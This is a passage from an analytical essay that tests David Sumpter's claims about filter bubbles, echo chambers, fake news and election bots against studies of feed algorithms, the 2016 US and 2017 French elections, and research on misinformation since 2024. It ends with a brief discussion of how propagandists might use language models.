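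This is the most serious evidence against Sumpter's reassurance, but it is not evidence for Pariser's filter bubble. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic feeds. So by this measure the algorithm showed Democrats more from the other side, not less. It raised the conservative share for Republicans and independents too, from 52.4% to 54.2%, and their opinions seem to account for most of the change. An algorithm can evidently influence politics by pushing everyone in one direction, without sealing anyone off. (With political activists, as opposed to political posts in general, it did favour each user's own side.)

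The result on switching the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 people who had deliberately avoided it, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The result also concerns only one platform under one owner, although Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company.

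### Re-ranking the feed

Other researchers have changed the ranking instead of turning it off. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. Participants rated each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. After ten days with fewer hostile posts, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one was about 2 degrees smaller. According to Stray and colleagues, that gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades.

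Stray and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives:

- moving up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion
- doing the same while moving down insults and outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the two parties
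- replacing them with posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats
- adding news from credible outlets across the political spectrum

Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees. Only two had a statistically significant effect individually: adding news, and moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down. Time spent on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. People's knowledge of the news, their empathy for the other side and their support for partisan violence did not change.

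The experiment shows that altering a feed can change how people feel about the other party, which the Meta studies had failed to find. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, takes the results to suggest that the platforms' default algorithms tend to polarise people. That doesn't quite follow, because adding good news coverage could make people a little less hostile even if the original feed wasn't harmful and only lacked something helpful.

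The effects might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed at once. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the people writing the posts had no reason to adapt. Experiments on a few thousand users cannot measure the effects of a platform-wide change, so researchers have to use models. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed for all users would reduce retweets by an average of 1.5 per user and spread attention more evenly among the accounts people already follow. Engagement rose in about a third of the simulated runs, so even the direction of the effect on engagement is uncertain.

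### What happened when Facebook changed everyone's feed

Facebook provided a real case in January 2018, when it began to favour posts that came through people's closer contacts. In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw used Meta's data on American users from 2017 to 2019 to estimate how much the change increased homophily, the tendency of users to receive news from people like themselves. He then estimated how a rise in homophily affected the way people treated the news.

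For every 1% increase in homophily, the engagement advantage of unreliable articles over reliable ones grew by 0.41%. Tribalism, Shaw's term for how much more people engage with agreeable stories than with disagreeable ones once they have seen them, grew by 0.46%. The average divisiveness of shared articles rose by only 0.05%, and Shaw advises caution about that figure because a language model estimated which articles were divisive.

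People's feeds matched their political views slightly less afterwards, because the update also reduced the number of posts directly from publishers. But people behaved in a more partisan way. Shaw explains this by saying that they share one-sided stories more readily when they expect their audience to approve. He calls this an "agitation bubble", and it requires no change in anyone's beliefs. It is closer to one of Sunstein's two explanations for group polarization, that people want the group's approval, than to anything in Pariser.

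The weak point is Shaw's assumption that the update affected these outcomes only through homophily. Facebook changed several things at once, and the loss of publishers' posts might have altered people's habits by itself. Shaw measured engagement, so his results are compatible with the experiments in which attitudes stayed the same. Researchers who look only at attitudes could miss an effect like this.

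### Bruns's case against both terms

Axel Bruns thinks the debate uses the wrong concepts. He argues in *Simple Explanations in a Complex World* and in the chapter on hyperconnectivity that echo chambers and filter bubbles would have to be almost completely closed to detach people from reality as their proponents fear. Seeing somewhat more of one's own side is not enough. Most people don't care much about politics, and they connect with relatives, colleagues and fellow hobbyists regardless of how they vote. Before the 2016 election, many Facebook users tried to remove posts supporting the other candidate from their feeds but couldn't.

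Bruns argues that committed partisans are not isolated either, because they need to know what their enemies are saying. He cites a finding that visitors to Stormfront, a fascist website, were more likely to read the New York Times than visitors to Yahoo! News were. The far-right site Breitbart often links to the Times to attack it. Extremists also want recruits, and they can only find them among people who do not yet agree with them. Bruns therefore blames too much connection rather than too little. A literature review for the Royal Society likewise found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis and concluded that echo chambers are much less widespread than people assume.

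Bruns argues persuasively against filter bubbles and echo chambers in their strict sense, but defining them so strictly makes them easier to reject. The users in Gauthier's experiment and in Shaw's data were not sealed off from opposing views, yet the feed still affected their opinions or behaviour. Bruns makes an exception for X, where he says Musk has deliberately promoted his allies and hidden his critics to create a "pro-fascist" filter bubble. The term fits poorly even there, because in 2023 the algorithm was showing Democrats more conservative posts than they would otherwise have seen.

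Bruns and Sumpter largely agree that ordinary users have politically mixed networks because they form them for reasons other than politics. Sumpter finds this mixing reassuring, since it brings people into contact with opposing views. But Bruns points out that partisans often read the other side only to ridicule it, and that the links that connect a Remain-voting scientist to Leave voters can also help propagandists reach ordinary users.

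## Whether fake news and conspiracy groups sway elections

### What Americans remembered of the fake news of 2016

For the 2016 US election, Sumpter relied mainly on two economists, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow. They collected 156 false stories from the three months before the vote. Facebook users had shared these stories about 38 million times, and about 80% of the shares were of stories favouring Trump.

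In late November 2016 Allcott and Gentzkow showed headlines to 1,208 American adults and asked whether they remembered seeing each one before the election and whether they had believed it at the time. Some headlines were true, some came from fake stories that had circulated, and some were fakes the researchers had invented for the survey. On average, 15% of people said they remembered a circulating fake headline, and 8% said they remembered and had believed it. For the invented headlines the figures were about 14% and 8%.

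Nobody could have seen the invented headlines, so the 14% measures false memory. People often assume they have seen a headline if it sounds plausible. If the invented headlines were as plausible as the circulating ones, the gap between the two rates is the share of people who saw a fake story and remembered it. The gap was 1.2 percentage points, and the researchers could rule out a gap above 2.9 points.

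A typical fake headline in the survey had about 0.386 million Facebook shares, which works out to roughly 0.03 remembered stories per adult for every million shares. Multiplying by 38 million shares gives 1.14 remembered fake stories per adult. Allcott and Gentzkow also made an estimate that did not depend on memory, assuming at most 20 page visits per share, which comes to about three visits per adult.

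In the extract on Literary Hub, Sumpter writes that only 8% of people in the study believed fake news stories. But the 8% is an average per headline, so the share of people who believed at least one was probably higher. More than half of those who said they remembered a fake headline had believed it.

### From belief to votes

Sumpter argued that few people believe fake news, that the people who believe it already support the side it favours, and that undecided voters believe it least. Since undecided voters settle elections, he thought fake news was unlikely to change the result.

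Allcott and Gentzkow's survey supports him on partisanship. Democrats were 17 percentage points more likely to believe a headline that suited their side than one that didn't, and Republicans 15 points. But the survey did not find that undecided voters were the least likely to believe fake news. People who made up their minds in the last three months were about as good at recognising false headlines as everyone else, though they favoured their own side's headlines by about 10 points less. So a false story might move them more easily than it would a committed voter.

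A story might also affect an election by persuading a candidate's committed supporters to vote instead of staying at home. If the electorate is evenly split between two candidates and 60% of each side votes, a story that brings out one in fifty of the non-voters on one side makes that side win by about 0.7 percentage points. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2016, but a survey of what people believed could not have detected it.

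A small effect can change the result only if the race is close. Allcott and Gentzkow cited an estimate that one extra television advert changes vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a fake story was as persuasive as an advert, the fake news of 2016 changed vote shares by a few hundredths of a point at most. Hillary Clinton needed Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Michigan to win, where Trump's largest lead was about 0.8 points. By a rough calculation, each fake story would have had to be about 17 times as persuasive as an advert to reverse the result, or about six times if adults read three stories each. That seems unlikely, though news that the Pope has endorsed a candidate is more surprising than most adverts and so might be more persuasive. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush won by 537 votes out of nearly six million, so a change of a hundredth of a point would have been enough to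 reverse the result.

Sumpter was therefore right that there was no concrete evidence of fake news changing an election, but the lack of evidence does not show that it never has. A survey of 1,208 people has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points, so even if it measured votes directly, it could miss a shift large enough to decide a close race. Allcott and Gentzkow declined to say whether fake news had been decisive. Their figures make a large effect improbable but do not rule out a small one.

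### Macedonian websites and Russian adverts

Some of the fake stories came from teenagers in Macedonia who ran websites for the advertising income. According to Sumpter, the most successful of them said he earned at most $4,000 a month, and only in the four months before the election. Sumpter thought this was too little to attract the kind of spammers who had overrun product searches. But up to $16,000 in four months is a lot for a teenager, and a false story costs almost nothing to write. Low profits also don't deter people whose motives are political.

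Sumpter compared the hundreds of thousands of dollars that Russian-backed organisations spent on Facebook and Twitter adverts with the more than one billion dollars that candidates spend on a presidential campaign. This comparison leaves out the free posts from Russian accounts.

Data on what people saw are better evidence for his conclusion. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) discusses the widely quoted estimate that posts by Russian trolls reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook. Those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian influence accounts, and researchers found no link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. This research doesn't cover the Democratic emails that Russian intelligence officers stole, which newspapers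 and television reported at length.

### The #MacronLeaks bots

Sumpter's French case also involved stolen emails. Two days before the presidential run-off in May 2017, someone posted documents hacked from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Twitter accounts spread them under the hashtag #MacronLeaks, along with allegations of tax fraud. Investigators later concluded that the documents were genuine but did not support the allegations, so this was not fake news in the strict sense.

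Emilio Ferrara (2017), in *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations*, collected nearly 17 million tweets about the election and looked for bots, which are accounts that software controls. His program used ten facts about each account, such as its number of followers and whether the owner had customised the profile, to estimate the probability that it was a bot. On accounts that researchers had already labelled, the program was right 92% of the time. Sumpter's figure of 89% is for a different test, in which the program compares one bot with one human and has to pick out the bot.

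The program classified 18% of the 99,378 accounts that tweeted about the leaks as bots, which is probably too high. If it wrongly flagged 8% of the humans and missed 8% of the bots, the true share was closer to 12%.

Sumpter wrote that bots largely ran the campaign, but Ferrara found that they posted less than human users. Ferrara's averages imply that bots wrote only about one in seven of the tweets. They may have had more influence than this suggests, because their bursts of activity often came slightly before those of human users.

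The leaks accounted for about 2% of all the election tweets Ferrara collected. Sumpter puts the share at around 10% in the last two days, when French law stopped newspapers and broadcasters from reporting on politics, and the hashtag reached Twitter's trending lists. But most of the tweets were in English, and the most common terms in the users' profiles were "MAGA" and "Trump", so the campaign had mainly reached Americans who could not vote in France.

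Macron won with 66% of the vote. Sumpter concluded that the bots had at most a very minor effect on French voters. That is plausible, but Ferrara studied who posted about the leaks, not who read about them. Macron's margin was so wide that the leaks could have lowered his share by a percentage point or two without anyone noticing. The case is good evidence that a clumsy foreign campaign can fail to reach many people, but it does not show how much a better one could affect a close race.

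### Conspiracy groups and the people who argue with them

Sumpter accepted that conspiracy theorists do form echo chambers. He drew on a 2016 paper, *Echo Chambers*, in which Del Vicario, Vivaldo and colleagues studied 835 days of comments on Italian Facebook pages about science and about conspiracy theories. They counted users as members of a community if at least 95% of their comments were on its side. People joining made up more than 99% of the movement in and out of the communities.

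Users who commented more tended to be more negative, among both science followers and conspiracy theorists. "Becoming a dedicated member of an echo chamber is not a route to happiness", Sumpter wrote in a passage that *Also Liked* quotes.

Membership in these echo chambers was based on comments, so a user with five comments, all on conspiracy pages, counted as a member even if she read a newspaper every morning. In a related study of 73 Italian Facebook pages with more than a million users, the conspiracy pages attracted three times as many people as the science pages, according to Scientific American.

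In his 2018 interview with Uppsala University, Sumpter cited American studies that estimated that 1 to 5% of the population belong to conspiracy groups in their own bubbles. He repeated his point that outsiders argue back once such groups grow.

The Italian data seem to fit this, because the conspiracy community grew quickly and then levelled off. Del Vicario and colleagues got the best fit from a logistic model, whose simplest form is dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the number of members, r is the initial growth rate and K is the maximum size. If K is 100,000, a group of 1,000 grows at 99% of its initial rate and a group of 50,000 at half. But the equation does not explain what sets the maximum. Opposition from outsiders might limit the group, or it might run out of interested people. The science community levelled off in the same way, which makes the second explanation at least as likely.

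Zollo, Bessi and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking in a world of tribes*, tested the effect of counter-arguments more directly by examining 50,220 posts debunking conspiracy theories on American Facebook pages between 2010 and 2014. Of 9.8 million users who almost exclusively liked conspiracy posts, only 117,736, or 1.2%, commented on a debunking post. Those who did then liked and commented on conspiracy posts more often than before. Users who had not commented were 1.76 times as likely to stop engaging with conspiracy news.

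This does not prove that debunking backfires, because the people who commented were already more active and may have gone looking for arguments as their interest was rising. Still, the study suggests that committed believers are hard to convert. But Sumpter's claim was about groups that spread beyond their core, and the same data support that claim better. About 44% of the comments on debunking posts came from people who belonged to neither camp. If counter-arguments reach people who might otherwise join, they could limit a group's growth without changing any member's mind.

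Even a group that stops growing can be large enough to matter. Between 1 and 5% of American adults is roughly 2.5 to 13 million people. Most of them presumably have firm political views, so they are unlikely to switch parties. But a small group can do serious harm in other ways, such as by refusing vaccines or attacking people.

### Did Sumpter choose studies that suited him?

Jakub Bandoch, a social scientist at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Poland, reviewed the Polish edition of the book. In *Algorytmy kontra ludzie. Niesocjologiczna analiza wpływu najnowszych technologii na życie społeczne*, Bandoch (2021) says the book's greatest flaw is that Sumpter cites almost exclusively research whose results match his own. As a counterexample, he cites work by Fabiana Zollo and Walter Quattrociocchi, who found that believers in a conspiracy theory accepted and shared false information that supported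 it.

This is not a strong example. Zollo and Quattrociocchi belong to the same research group as Del Vicario, whose work Sumpter discusses at some length, and Sumpter agrees that conspiracy theorists live in echo chambers. Zollo and Quattrociocchi's finding is about what committed believers accept, so it does not contradict Sumpter's view that fake news rarely changes votes.

Bandoch's complaint is stronger if it is about how Sumpter read his evidence. Sumpter treated a result about undecided voters' partisanship as a result about their gullibility. He also called it "a minor effect" that liberals saw less diverse opinion than conservatives, although liberals' choice of friends on Facebook had nearly halved the cross-cutting share of their news. Both readings favour his argument. But Sumpter also conceded that a government could sway an election, which a purely one-sided author might have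 left out.

### The dispute since 2024

In 2017, a lack of evidence might have meant only that few people had looked, but that explanation is weaker now. In *False memories to fake news*, Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026) counted 3,380 academic papers from 2023 with "misinformation" in their title, abstract or other catalogue data, up from 118 in 2011.

Budak and colleagues reviewed this research and concluded that most people see little false or extremist content, and that a small fringe, often people who already hold extreme views, sees most of it. During the 2016 campaign, the fifth of Americans whose news reading was most conservative made 62% of the visits to 490 websites listed as untrustworthy. Budak and colleagues think the public debate exaggerates the role of algorithms, because the heaviest consumers of such material usually seek it out.

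For elections, this largely supports Sumpter, since people on the fringe are the least likely to change sides. But Budak and colleagues still think the problem is harmful, and they want companies to measure what happens on the fringe instead of publishing averages. They also warn that nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Only 13% of the time Facebook spent finding and dealing with misleading content in 2020 went to material from outside the United States. Sumpter's cases came from the United States and France, so his conclusion might not hold in a country with weak newspapers and little moderation.

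Many psychologists remained concerned. In *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) argue that misinformation, defined reasonably broadly, is common enough to matter and affects important beliefs and behaviour. Estimates of how common it is depend heavily on the definition. An article from the Pulitzer Center cites a 2020 finding that fabricated news made up only 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. Including misleading stories from genuine newspapers would raise the figure, but Brendan Nyhan, a researcher who worked with Budak, objects in the same article to using one term for everything. Sumpter wrote about fabricated stories, so the low figure is the right one for judging his argument, but it doesn't show whether voters are well informed.

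The two sides also disagree about causes. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, accept that false stories shape the form of people's mistaken beliefs, but deny that this means the stories cause behaviour such as refusing vaccines. In their view, mistrust and polarisation explain both why people accept false stories and why they act as they do. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that the influence runs both ways and that researchers must count indirect as well as direct effects.

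Suppose a voter who distrusts the government reads that officials have rigged an election, and then doesn't vote. If Altay and Mercier are right, she would probably have found another reason not to vote even without the story. If Tay and colleagues are right, the story may have deepened her distrust and made her more likely to believe the next one. An experiment that shows people a single headline might not detect this effect, because the distrust might take years to build up.

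Sumpter's argument has the same gap because it considers only how a story affects the votes of people who read it. Politicians and journalists can spread a false claim to far more people than saw it online, as Budak and colleagues themselves point out. That may be a good reason to worry more about politicians than about algorithms, but it means that low online exposure is not enough to determine how much a false story matters.

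### Language models and propaganda

In 2018 Sumpter thought the biggest limitation of the algorithms at Google, Facebook and Twitter was that they "don't properly understand the meaning" of what people share. Bandoch took this to be one of Sumpter's reasons for treating fake news as insignificant noise.

Language models have made this premise outdated. They can summarise a post, follow its argument and rewrite it for a different audience, whether or not that counts as understanding. Platforms can use them to recognise false stories that earlier software would have missed, but propagandists can use them too. The #MacronLeaks accounts posted mostly in English and repeated the same message. The people running them could have used a language model to write thousands of different posts in fluent French at very little cost.

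The bots also lacked an audience, which it could not have given them. Ferrara checked 13 of the most active bots by hand, and 12 had very few followers. MediaWell, a research guide from the Social Science Research Council, lists a 2026 article by Nyhan and colleagues titled "Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade".

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence campaigns it has banned from ChatGPT, including Russian and Iranian ones. It says their posts generally got little engagement, so easily produced, fluent text does not seem to have been enough to attract readers.

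But the reports cannot rule out that propaganda reaches more people than it did in 2016. A campaign could, for instance, reach the readers of real news sites by using a language model to write articles under the names of invented journalists and offering them to those sites. A count of likes on fake accounts would miss these readers. OpenAI can report only on operators it catches using its own products, and anyone can run a freely downloadable model without the company knowing. A chatbot can also hold a long private conversation with a single voter, which no Twitter bot of 2017 could do, and counting posts and articles would not measure the effect of such conversations.
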